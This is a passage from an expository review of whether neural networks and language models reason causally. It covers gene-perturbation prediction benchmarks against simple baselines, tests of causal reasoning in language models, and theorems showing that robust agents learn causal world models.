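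A network can rely on borrowed assumptions and still reason causally. Human statisticians rely on them too, because nobody can reason causally from observational data without them. The 60% figure for compulsory exercise, for example, holds only if age is the only confounder.

But a statistician can do more with an assumption than these networks can. Suppose a colleague tells her that wealth, which nobody recorded, also affects both exercise and health. She can withdraw the 60%, work out how strong the effect of wealth would have to be to change her conclusion, or look for an instrument such as the gym lottery. CausalPFN would give the same answer as before, because the table has not changed and the network has no input for this new information. Its user would have to switch to a network with a different prior. *Use What You Know* narrows this gap by accepting some information about the graph,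 and the bounds network of Javurek and colleagues narrows it by letting the user adjust the limit on hidden confounding.

The statistician also chose her assumption because of what she knows about exercise, age and health. The simulators' designers chose theirs without seeing the user's data, so someone still has to judge whether those assumptions fit it. The networks have learned a general method for combining assumptions with data. That is a substantial part of causal inference, and CausalPFN's results suggest that a network can do it well when its assumptions hold. Every round of the networks' training included a simulated intervention, so they did not learn cause and effect from observational data.

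## Checking predictions of real experiments against simple baselines

The causal foundation models learned from simulated interventions. Biologists carry out thousands of real ones, and a network trained on the results might predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. In the usual experiment, called Perturb-seq, researchers use the molecular tool CRISPR to turn a chosen gene down ("knock it down") or up in living cells, then count the RNA molecules in each cell to measure how active its genes are. Counting destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after the intervention. Instead, they compare the average of many treated cells with the average of control cells, in which CRISPR had no target. The effect of the intervention is the difference between these averages, with one value for each of the thousands of genes measured.

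These are interventional data, so a network can learn the effects of the tested genes directly, but generalising to new cases is hard. A test may hold out a gene that was not perturbed in the training data, a pair of genes that were perturbed only separately, or a cell line (a type of cell that laboratories keep growing). To predict the effect of an unseen gene, a network needs information that relates that gene to the ones in its training data. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2024) describes GEARS, a network that uses the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of known gene functions. The foundation models scGPT and scFoundation rely on patterns learned in pretraining on the gene activity of millions of cells.

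### Why a high correlation can mean little

A popular score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity across all genes. In an invented example, a cell has six genes, and a knockdown raises the activity of gene C and lowers that of gene D.

| Gene | Control cells | Measured after knockdown | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 5 |
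| D | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network gets both changes backwards, yet its prediction correlates with the measurements at 0.95. Predicting that nothing changes would score 0.99. Both scores are high because the differences between active and quiet genes persist after the knockdown and are much larger than its effect. If we subtract the control values first and correlate only the changes, the network scores −1.

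Real screens have the same problem. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (Piao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that often only 1–10% of measured genes respond strongly. A network trained to minimise its total error therefore reduces that error most by predicting the other genes correctly, and it learns to predict changes that are too small.

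Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, measured the difference between the two scores for GEARS on 509 unseen knockdowns in K562, a leukaemia cell line. GEARS scored 0.977 on overall activity and 0.076 on changes. Predicting the average training change every time, whichever gene was the target, scored 0.986 and 0.267. (Gao trained on only 30 cells per knockdown to fit a small graphics card, which may have held GEARS back.)

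The average does so well because many knockdowns have similar effects, such as slower growth and a stress response. If nearly every knockdown in the invented cell raised C and lowered D, someone could predict the changes with perfect correlation without knowing which gene the researchers had targeted. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) found that simple averages performed about as well as GEARS, scGPT and an older network called CPA across ten datasets. The baseline to beat is therefore the average training response. Roohani and colleagues had compared GEARS with weaker models on unseen genes, including one that predicts no change.

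Some scores do not depend on which gene changed. In *AmbiModBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) shuffled the gene labels on measured responses, and two distance measures stayed the same because they compare only the overall spread of values.

### The 2025 comparison with linear models

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep networks, five of them foundation models, with deliberately simple baselines.

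The test on gene pairs used K562 cells in which researchers had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and the other 62 pairs served as the test, with five random splits. The additive baseline uses no pairs at all:

prediction for A and B together = level with A + level with B − control level

If a measured gene's activity is 5 in control cells, 7 with A turned up and 6 with B turned up, the baseline predicts 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 with both turned up. Every network had a substantially larger error than the baseline, measured as the distance between predicted and observed activity over the 1,000 most active genes. Other scores and other sets of genes gave the same overall result.

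The additive baseline cannot predict an interaction, a joint effect that differs from the sum of the single effects. Knowledge of how genes work together should help most in predicting interactions. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 of them among the 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. They counted a network as predicting an interaction when its prediction was far enough from the sum. None of the networks did better than a baseline that always predicts the control level. That baseline counts as predicting an interaction wherever the single effects add up to a large change. In the example, it predicts 5, which is 3 away from the sum. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and they were usually wrong when they did.

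For unseen single genes, the comparison used knockdowns from two K562 datasets and one from RPE1, a line of retinal cells, with between 24 and 210 test genes in each and two splits. One baseline was the average over the training knockdowns. The other was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the measured activity, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each knockdown, and b is the average of each row. G has ten numbers for each measured gene, P has ten for each knocked-down gene, and W is a ten-by-ten table of weights. The numbers in G and P come from the main patterns of variation in the training data, so fitting the model means finding only the 100 weights in W. None of the deep networks in this test consistently beat the linear model, or even the average.

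One version of the linear model consistently beat everything else. It took P from knockdown experiments in a different cell line, using RPE1 data to predict K562 and K562 data to predict RPE1. Data from these other interventions improved predictions much more than gene descriptions from the foundation models' pretraining did.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check their code, so careless use is an unlikely explanation for the result. For these models and datasets, the result counts against the claim of generalisation, since a network that had learned what an unseen gene does should beat a forecast that ignores which gene it is. It does not show that no network could succeed, and limitations in the data can also produce a tie. In *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, Csendes, Sanz and colleagues (2025) also found that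 the training average beat scGPT and scFoundation in most cases, but warned that responses in some standard datasets may vary too little to separate good models from bad ones.

### Unseen genes: the evidence from 2026

The dispute has continued. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites six studies in which foundation models failed to beat simple linear baselines, and three in which researchers looked for measures on which the models do better.

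In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on unseen knockdowns in six datasets, including K562, RPE1, the liver line HepG2 and the T-cell line Jurkat. They split each dataset five ways and ran every method with its default settings. The table gives average scores on the genes that changed most, up to 200 per knockdown. Overlap is the share of those genes that the method also ranked among the most changed.

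| Method | Correlation of changes | Squared error | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with Gene Ontology | 0.548 | 0.127 | 7.2% |
| Random forest with scFoundation's gene descriptions | 0.519 | 0.118 | 7.1% |
| Training average | 0.489 | 0.124 | 6.7% |
| Linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 0.477 | 0.143 | 6.1% |
| GEARS | 0.452 | 0.165 | 6.3% |
| Large Perturbation Model (a network) | 0.267 | 0.251 | 4.4% |

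A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees and is much simpler than a deep network. Both networks do worse than the training average on all three measures, but so does the linear model. Panagopoulos and colleagues suggest that the linear model did better in 2025 because that comparison scored predictions for the most active genes instead of those that changed. With an overlap of 7%, even the best method misses most of the genes that matter.

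They also found a flaw in precision, a score that depends on how many genes a method predicts to change significantly. Many methods predict a single profile for each knockdown, and the scoring software copies it once for each real cell. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6. For a baseline that returns the average control cell, the test gave significant results in 69% of cases. Extending the list of scored genes from 50 to as many as 4,000 changed the winner on precision in 87% of comparisons.

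Huang and colleagues tested whether methods beat the training average by counting how many of the 100 genes with the strongest responses each method predicted to change in the right direction. In RPE1, a simple regression method that uses descriptions of protein sequences got 2.3 more genes right than the average did, over six splits. This gain vanished when the method trained on only a tenth of the knockdowns, so some methods that fail to beat the average may have had too little training data. The regression method had no detectable gain in K562. The one neural network in the study showed no gain over the average in any dataset, though they tried only one configuration of it.

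Other results favour networks. Piao and colleagues built one that selects a small set of related genes for each knockdown, and they report that it beat existing methods on unseen genes in K562, RPE1, HepG2 and Jurkat cells. It improved most on the genes that respond. Gao retrained GEARS with a reward for predictions that correlate with the measured changes. The correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.179, still below the 0.267 achieved by the average, but the retrained network predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of genes, compared with 57% for the average.

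### Unseen cell lines and gene pairs

When a test holds out a cell line, the training data often include the same knockdown in other lines, so an obvious baseline is to copy the effect measured in those lines. *OCCAM* (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 2026) compared this "transfer" baseline with a new network on three cell lines, using the correlation of changes and a discrimination score. The discrimination score measures how close the prediction is to the right knockdown's measured effect, compared with the effects of other knockdowns, and chance level is 0.5.

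In HepG2, the network's training data included other knockdowns from that line, but included the 611 test knockdowns only in Jurkat or RPE1. The network scored 0.400 on the correlation of changes, compared with 0.233 for transfer. Its score also exceeds the 0.372 between two halves of the real cells, which is possible because each half is noisy. Its discrimination score of 0.761 was the best of any method and puts the right knockdown at about 146th place out of 611 on average.

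The network did worse in cell lines entirely absent from its training data. In K562 and in H1, a line of embryonic stem cells, it still had the best discrimination scores, but transfer had a higher correlation of changes. Using the average control cell as the prediction gave a smaller error in predicted activity than any network did. In H1, that error was about ten times smaller than OCCAM's.

OCCAM also beat the additive baseline on 111 gene pairs in K562, from the same screen that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used. The network trained only on single genes and predicted a pair by applying one change after the other. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.853, compared with 0.833 for the additive baseline, and the network's average error was about 16% lower. The gain in correlation was twice as large for pairs whose joint effect was far from the sum of the single effects.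 The additive baseline was still better at telling the pairs apart.

A stronger linear baseline might have narrowed OCCAM's lead in HepG2. In *How Far Can Linear Go?*, Sharma and Zelezniak (2026) gave each knockdown a short code shared by all cell lines and fitted separate weights for each line. They held out K562, RPE1, HepG2 and Jurkat in turn, fitted the weights on 80% of the held-out line's knockdowns and predicted the rest. Their model's correlation of changes averaged 0.47, higher than that of State, a deep network designed for new cell lines. A general-purpose network that also received outside knowledge about genes scored 0.48.

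Beating such baselines is evidence that a network predicts better, and it supports the claim that the network generalises in the kind of test used. It does not show that the network has learned which gene acts on which. Knocking down different members of one protein complex has similar effects, so a network can do well by finding a similar gene and copying its response. Gao estimated how well copying could work by using the true answers to choose the most similar training knockdowns and averaging their measured effects. This scored 0.592 in K562, far above every real method in that study. No real method could choose its neighbours that way, but a rule with no causal graph could outscore all the networks in the study if it knew which responses to copy. OCCAM's inputs include gene networks, protein sequences and text about genes, all of which help to identify similar genes.

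### Naming the gene responsible

If a network's predictions are specific to each knockdown, they should also help identify which gene researchers knocked down in cells from a new line. One can compare the cells with the network's predicted profile for each candidate gene and rank the candidates by how closely they match. Sharma and Zelezniak report how often the right gene was among the top 10 of 1,157 candidates, averaged over the cell lines HepG2, Jurkat, K562 and RPE1.

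| Method | Right gene in the top 10 |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.9% |
| GEARS | 1% |
| scGPT | 4% |
| GenePert | 6% |
| Picking the genes whose own activity fell most | 18% |
| ExPert | 54% |
| BiPert-ID | 66% |

ExPert is a deep network built to identify which gene was perturbed. Its developers adapted GEARS, scGPT and GenePert, which predict the effects of perturbations, to the same task. GEARS performed at chance. The other two did several times better than chance but far worse than checking which genes' expression had dropped.

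The adaptation may explain part of this. Sharma and Zelezniak rebuilt GenePert, itself a linear model that uses text about genes, and it scored 36% for knockdowns in its training data and 8% for others. After the shared response was removed, State's predictions for a new cell line agreed with the measured effects no better than a plain average over the three training lines did. The predictions identified 12% of knockdowns, compared with 27% for that average. In both cases, the information specific to a knockdown mostly failed to carry over to new genes or new cell lines.

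BiPert-ID, Sharma and Zelezniak's own method, needs no training. It stores each knockdown's average measured effect in other cell lines, minus the response that all knockdowns share, then looks for the best match and checks whether the candidate gene's own activity has dropped. ExPert does better when the training data include cells from the same donor under another condition (75% to 44%), but BiPert-ID does better for every new donor and for nine of ten new cell lines. So the method that is better at identifying causes in unfamiliar cells is close to a lookup table and doesn't represent how one gene affects another.

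## Ruling out recitation in language models

BiPert-ID identifies the gene behind a change by looking up stored effects, and a language model may similarly rely on sentences it has memorized. Its training text describes the results of interventions and often states what causes what, so a model can answer "Does smoking cause cancer?" without causal reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues kept a causal link out of their agent's training, but this is hardly possible for a language model because nobody has a list of the links its training text mentions.

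### Causal facts that correlate in text

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that language models only recite causal facts. One of its examples is that temperature falls with altitude. A person can infer this from measurements at many heights, given suitable assumptions, or read it on Wikipedia. According to the paper, only inferring it resembles understanding.

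Zečević and colleagues point out a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem, which is that text data may contain the necessary causal assumptions. They call one causal model "meta" to another if observational data from the first can be used to answer questions about interventions in the second. A variable in the meta model can be a causal fact, such as the whole graph of the other model.

They illustrate this with the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because rich countries have more of both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Half of the rich countries eat a lot of chocolate and, independently, half of them win many prizes, while poor countries do neither. So a quarter of all countries win many prizes, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do, because they are all rich. If every country were made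 to eat a lot of chocolate, still only a quarter would win many prizes. A meta model whose only variable records the first model's graph is enough to choose between the two figures. The graph has no arrow from chocolate to prizes, so the share under the intervention is a quarter.

Ordinary text can record the results of interventions. Suppose that trials have tested 20 headache drugs, ten of which work, and that journalists have written 100 articles about each drug, 90 of which give the correct verdict. A program that repeats the most common verdict for each drug will be right about all 20. It has learned only which verdict appears most often with each drug's name, but those verdicts are usually correct because they come from the trials. If we describe a trial of a new drug and ask whether the drug works, the program will have no verdict to repeat.

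Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model gives the right causal answer exactly when that answer minimises its training error. They say that proving this would require identifying the meta model behind the training text, showing that the causal facts in that model are the answers that minimise training error, and showing that language models give those answers. They consider the first two steps close to infeasible and tested only the third, so their experiments show how often models gave the right answer but not why they gave it.

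The recitation conjecture explains success on known facts well, and it explains some errors, since text also contains false causal statements. It has more difficulty explaining correct answers about invented systems, because no article covers whether a "Quab" causes a "Wahrg". A defender could reply that text contains many arguments of the form "A causes B and B causes C, so A causes C", and that the model repeats this pattern with new words. But correctly applying a general pattern to new cases is following a rule, which is much more than repeating a fact.

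Their own tests included invented systems. On six questions about chains of made-up things, GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six. On 20 questions about chains of letters, the score of an older model, OPT, rose from 20% to 80% when the prompt included worked examples. But always answering "yes" would have scored 75%, and OPT tended to give the same answer to every question. Worked examples also show the model the method, as they did for the language model that Lampinen and colleagues tested.

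### Systems that contradict common knowledge

Invented names prevent a model from using what it learned in training about the real things. A system that contradicts common knowledge is a harder test, because a model that recites will give a wrong answer.

Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, described small causal graphs in words and asked how an intervention would change them. In one kind of item, the prompt states that altitude causes age and age causes temperature, and that there are no other causal relations. Somebody then sets age to a fixed value. The correct answers are:

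| Question | Before the intervention | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Does altitude cause a change in age? | Yes | No |
| Does altitude cause a change in temperature? | Yes | No |
| Does age cause a change in temperature? | Yes | Yes |

Setting age removes the arrow from altitude to age, so altitude can no longer affect temperature in this system. A model that recites will answer that it still does. A model earned credit only if it answered correctly for both the original and the changed graph.

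On items like the second question, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o were right every time. GPT-4 was right in 73% of cases, compared with 80% when random letters replaced the words. These results were promising in 2024, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 73%, from 100% with letters, when the prompt stated that one variable caused an unrelated one, such as age causing temperature, and someone set the second variable.

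A model could also get many answers right by copying the stated arrows and ignoring the intervention. Kasetty and colleagues' list of correct answers shows that the intervention changes only 7 of the 22 relations they asked about, so this shortcut would get the other 15 right, or 68%. They therefore scored the changed relations separately, and the GPT-4 models did about as well on those as on the rest.

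### From stated correlations to causes

In the items above, the prompt gives the causal graph. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a test in which the prompt gives only correlations and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. The variables have letters for names, and a claim counts as true only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the correlations.

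Here is a small item in the same form. A closed system has three variables, A, B and C, and no hidden causes. A correlates with B, and B correlates with C. A also correlates with C, but not among cases with the same value of B. Does A directly cause B?

Three graphs fit these statements:

A → B → C

A ← B ← C

A ← B → C

Only the first has an arrow from A to B, so the correct answer is no. Now suppose that A and C do not correlate at all unless we look only at cases with the same value of B. In each of the three graphs above, A and C would correlate through B, so none of them fits any longer. The only graph that does is A → B ← C, and the answer becomes yes. (The test assumes that effects never cancel exactly, as they did in Woodward's example of the birth control pills.)

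In 2023, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29 for picking out the true claims, compared with 20 for random guessing. About 85% of the test claims are false, so always answering "no" would have been right more often than GPT-4 was.

Jin and colleagues then trained smaller models on about 200,000 items. The best reached an F1 score of 94.7, but fell to 55.5 when they reworded the claims and to 67.9 when they reversed the alphabet used for variable names, so that A became Z. Neither change affects the logic, so the model had evidently relied heavily on the templates used to write the items.

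### What current models score

Current models do far better on Corr2Cause without special training. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt containing the steps of the PC algorithm, a textbook method of causal discovery. With this prompt, GPT-5.4-mini scored 85.4. When it also had to write down the causal graph in a fixed format before answering, it scored 88.6 and was right on 96.5% of items. In this format, an arrow means that the edge points the same way in every graph that fits, and a plain line means that its direction varies among those graphs. In the first version of the small item above, A–B and B–C would be plain lines.

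The open model Qwen3.5-27B was also run on the reworded and renamed tests. The table gives its F1 scores, each from a single run, next to those of the best trained model of 2023.

| Model | Original items | Renamed variables | Reworded claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on the task in 2023 | 94.7 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with instructions | 73.0 | 72.3 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with instructions, writing the graph first | 86.4 | 82.8 | 84.2 |

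The newer model's score drops little when the wording changes, so the templates explain little of that score. Writing the graph also helps with systems larger than those in the original test. On random systems of seven variables, Qwen3.5-27B scored 28 without this step and 92 with it.

Other tests give a model an unfamiliar system and let it choose its own experiments. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the model has to find the direct causes of an outcome on a limited budget, and the variables have random strings for names. GPT-6 Astra and five other models were tested on the same 15 systems, and Astra found exactly the right set of causes in all of them.

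The main difficulty in this test is telling direct causes from indirect ones, which requires changing one variable while holding the others fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, found the right set of direct causes in 14 of 15 systems when it was given the results of such controlled experiments, but in only 9 of 15 when the other variables were free to change. When it chose its own experiments, it rarely ran a controlled one, and it ran none in 15 trials where it already had the graph and needed only to measure the effects. Across the 13 models, Liu and colleagues trace 94% of the errors in linear systems whose source they could identify to the choice of experiments rather than the final inference.

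The two weakest models on the 15 systems found exactly the right causes 13% and 33% of the time, although they had gathered decisive evidence on only 2% and 5% of the possible causes. Agents could justify an answer without a controlled experiment, because this test hides no variables and a suitable regression on observational records can also identify direct causes. But in 80% of the linear runs in which agents had collected enough records for this regression, they never ran it.

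Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *ACED*. An agent has 15 experiments to find out why a production system, such as a greenhouse, is failing, and to recommend a fix. The names are realistic, but a random process decides which of about 25 controls matters, so general knowledge is unreliable. A recommendation counts as a working fix if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement. For full acceptance, the agent must also explain the causes correctly. A separate part of the test contains causal questions that already specify what to compare.

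| Model | Specified questions answered correctly | Repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | under 4% |

The ability to answer a well-posed causal question evidently says little about the ability to find out what to ask. (The first column comes from an agent design that suits the GPT-6 models badly. On another set of questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 41% with this design and 77% with a simpler one.)

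Chen and colleagues also scored a simple script that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and tests them in order. It found a working fix in 51% of the same systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, the best model. A working fix is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning. Explanations are a better test, because the script was poor at explaining the causes. Only 55% of the working fixes that agents found came with a correct explanation. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes. Record-keeping was part of the problem, because each agent saw only its latest result and its own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see its full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%.

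Better predictions also did not mean a more accurate causal graph in CausaLab, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues that creates a new causal model for every episode. From observational records of systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency of a new crystal correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graph had an F1 score of only 0.47. When it could also intervene, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its graph's F1 score rose to 0.80. This may be because the prediction task doesn't require a correct graph. The new crystal's other properties are visible and nobody intervenes on it, so GPT-5.2 needs only a formula that links those properties to frequency, not knowledge of how they affect one another.

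*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested language models on open-ended counterfactual questions about the real world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all the models were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, which the paper attributes to the more stable mechanisms in those fields. Recitation could produce the same pattern, since textbooks describe such mechanisms in detail.

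### What a high score leaves open

A model may have seen the test items in training. Zečević and colleagues suspected this of GPT-4, because an early version of their work was already public and OpenAI's terms allowed the company to use the questions they had sent to earlier models. Corr2Cause has been public since 2023, and Jin and colleagues recommend it only for models that have not seen the data. Testing a model on newly generated systems ensures that it has not seen those particular answers, but a developer could still have trained it on thousands of similar systems. Liu and colleagues, for example, have published the code that generates theirs. Reliance on fixed templates is easier to rule out, because a tester can reword the items, as the table for Corr2Cause shows.

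Recitation is hardest to rule out when a model's written reasoning follows a textbook method. When Sun and colleagues replaced the steps of the PC algorithm in the prompt with only a request for a causal analysis, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 86 to 36, so most of its success at this task depended on being given the method. But the model did use the graph it wrote. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues showed it only a graph and a claim, then swapped the graph for another valid one in which the claim had the opposite truth value. The model changed its answer in 173 of 192 cases, whereas reordering the graph's entries changed it in two. When the model could also see the original correlations, it changed its answer to match the new graph in only 28% of cases, so it was weighing both sources.

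Whether correctly applying a textbook rule to a new case counts as causal reasoning depends on what one expects of a reasoner. The argument for counting it is that people reason this way too. A statistician learns the adjustment formula from a book and is not expected to rediscover it, but no book contains the answer for a new system, so she must work it out from the facts of that system. A model that does the same is doing more than the recitation the parrot argument describes.

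The argument against counting this as causal reasoning is that the rule already contains the causal knowledge, so applying it takes only logic. A short program can answer every Corr2Cause item correctly, since such a program produced the correct answers. If we replaced "causes" with a nonsense word throughout the instructions and questions, the steps would be the same. The rule's assumptions are also guaranteed to hold in these items, whereas a statistician has to judge whether they hold. Zečević and colleagues compare a model that applies such a rule to a child who carries out the steps of a calculation without understanding why they work, and they argue that only a problem posed without worked solutions can test understanding.

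The first answer is right about generalisation, since a model that correctly applies the rule to systems it has never seen does get new causal questions right, whatever we call the process. The second answer identifies a real gap, but experiments can measure it, because a model that merely follows steps should fail when it has to decide which evidence to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often failed in this way when given experiments that did not separate direct from indirect effects. In some of the failing systems that Chen and colleagues built, following the correlations would mean turning a control the wrong way. Across all their systems, Claude Opus 5.5 tested the controls that mattered in the helpful direction 44% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-6 Astra.

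## Recovering a causal model from behaviour alone

A language model can write down a causal graph for a tester to check. The 2019 networks could only pick a variable, so a tester would have had to infer their causal model from their picks. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that this is possible in principle if an agent chooses well under a large enough set of interventions. Their theorem shows that broad enough generalisation, the second of the four claims, implies recoverability, the third.

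The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. If an agent keeps getting good results however people disturb its surroundings, it must know how those results depend on their direct causes, how those causes depend on their own causes, and so on.

### What the theorem assumes

The agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing some variables. It then receives a utility, a numerical reward that depends on the decision and the environment. Its policy is the rule it uses to decide, and its regret is how much less expected utility that policy yields than the best possible one. Before deciding, the agent is told which intervention was made. This makes its task easier, so anything it needs to know here it would also need if it had to detect the intervention itself.

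The theorem uses local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Setting a variable to a constant is a local intervention, and so is adding two to it or swapping yes and no. Setting Y according to X is excluded because it would create a cycle if Y causes X, and ruling that out requires already knowing the graph. A mixture of local interventions applies one of them at random, with known probabilities.

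The main assumptions are:

- The agent's decision does not change anything in the environment that affects its utility. Predicting a patient's risk meets this condition, but steering a robot usually does not.
- No single policy is best in every environment, so the agent has some reason to care how its environment works.
- The variables have finitely many values and include every common cause, though the agent need not observe them all.
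- The investigator knows which variables exist and how the utility depends on them.

In the exact version, the agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments, its decisions then determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where one variable changes another's spread but not its average, and only the average matters to the utility.

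The causal hierarchy theorem shows that observational data are almost never enough to answer every interventional question. This is consistent with the result here that optimal decisions are almost always enough, because those decisions are responses to interventions.

### Finding the flip point

Suppose an agent guesses whether a variable Y is 0 or 1, and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. It does not see a second variable, X. We want to know the probability that Y is 1 when somebody sets X to 1, but the agent can only guess 0 or 1.

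If the agent hears that somebody has set X to 1, it guesses that Y is 1. This shows only that it treats the probability as above a half. To measure the probability, we mix in a second intervention, do(Y=0), with weight w. Y can now be 1 only when the first intervention applies, so

P(Y=1) = (1 − w) × P(Y=1 | do(X=1))

An optimal agent guesses 1 until the probability of 1 falls below a half. If its guess flips at w = 0.375, the unknown probability is 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

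Under do(X=0), the agent guesses 0, so we mix in do(Y=1) instead. The guess flips when do(Y=1) has a weight of 2/7, so under do(X=0) the probability that Y is 0 is 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7, and the probability that Y is 1 is 0.3. Setting X changes the probability that Y is 1 from 0.3 to 0.8, so X causes Y.

| What happens to X | Mixed with | Guess flips at | P(Y=1) without the mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
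| Set to 1 | do(Y=0) | 0.375 | 0.8 |
| Set to 0 | do(Y=1) | 2/7 | 0.3 |
| Left alone | do(Y=0) | 1/6 | 0.6 |

The last row lets us work out the rest of the causal model. Without an intervention on X, P(Y=1) is 0.3 plus 0.5 times P(X=1). The row gives P(Y=1) as 0.6, so P(X=1) is also 0.6. We have recovered the distribution of X, which the agent never saw, using only its guesses about Y.

This method can also distinguish between the two exercise models that produce identical observational records. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a person is healthy when everybody must exercise, and we mix in an intervention that makes everyone unhealthy, gradually increasing its weight. If exercise improves health, 60% of people are healthy before the mixing, and an optimal agent switches its guess to "unhealthy" when the weight reaches 1/6. If exercise does not improve health, 55% are healthy and the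 agent switches at 1/11.

The method cannot recover causal relationships downstream of the utility. If Y caused X, the agent's guesses about Y would be the same under every intervention on X. We would learn that X does not affect Y, but nothing about how Y affects X.

By the same reasoning, even perfect quiz answers in the 2019 experiments could not identify the graph. Suppose we gave a network all four possible quizzes after the four information steps. Each answer names one of four variables, so there are at most 4⁴ = 256 sets of answers, but there were 59,049 possible graphs. Recovering the graph would take finer questions, such as mixtures of interventions, which the networks never saw in training.

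### Agents that make mistakes

In the approximate version of the theorem, the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture. The error in each recovered probability is zero when δ is zero, and for small δ it grows in proportion to δ.

Suppose δ is 0.1 in the guessing example. The agent may then flip at any weight where the two guesses differ by at most 0.1 in expected reward, which under do(X=1) is any weight from about 0.31 to 0.44. Our estimate of the 0.8 could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89, and our estimate of the 0.3 anywhere from 0.22 to 0.36. We could still conclude that X causes Y, but we could not if the true probabilities were 0.8 and 0.78. Richens and Everitt's method includes an arrow only when the error ranges do not overlap, so it can miss weak arrows but never adds false ones.

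They also proved the converse. Someone with the causal model can compute the best policy for any utility that depends on the model's variables, and a slightly wrong model gives a policy with slight regret. Coping with all these interventions therefore requires the same information as an approximate causal model contains.

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and an arrow between them in a random direction. They allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions. The method still found the right direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

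Richens and Everitt ran these simulations without a neural network. They computed the optimal decision from the true causal model, then chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. The result shows that the method tolerates random errors. A trained network's errors may be systematic, for example if it always underestimates one effect, and such errors could do more harm.

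### From new environments to new goals

Most agents do change their surroundings. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the theorem to such agents, for example a factory robot that uses tools and transforms products. Its method for extracting the causal model uses optimal policies and can also use causal knowledge the investigator already has.

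*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. The agent sees the current state and, for every goal up to depth n, succeeds with a probability at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

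Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. We offer the agent two ways to succeed:

- step left, then press the button 20 times and see the door open at most k times
- step right, then press it 20 times and see the door open more than k times.

The first step commits the agent to one of these. If k is 5, it should step right, because the chance of more than five openings is 58%. If k is 6, it should step left, because the chance of at most six is 61%. The switch at k = 6 gives an estimate of 6/20, or 30%. The threshold k serves the same purpose here as the mixing weight in the guessing example.

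For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues proved that

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 at a depth of 101 and 0.022 at a depth of 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about its environment if it meets this standard on long enough goals. But if an agent is optimal only for goals one step ahead, its choices place no useful limit on the probabilities, because they show at most which action is more likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

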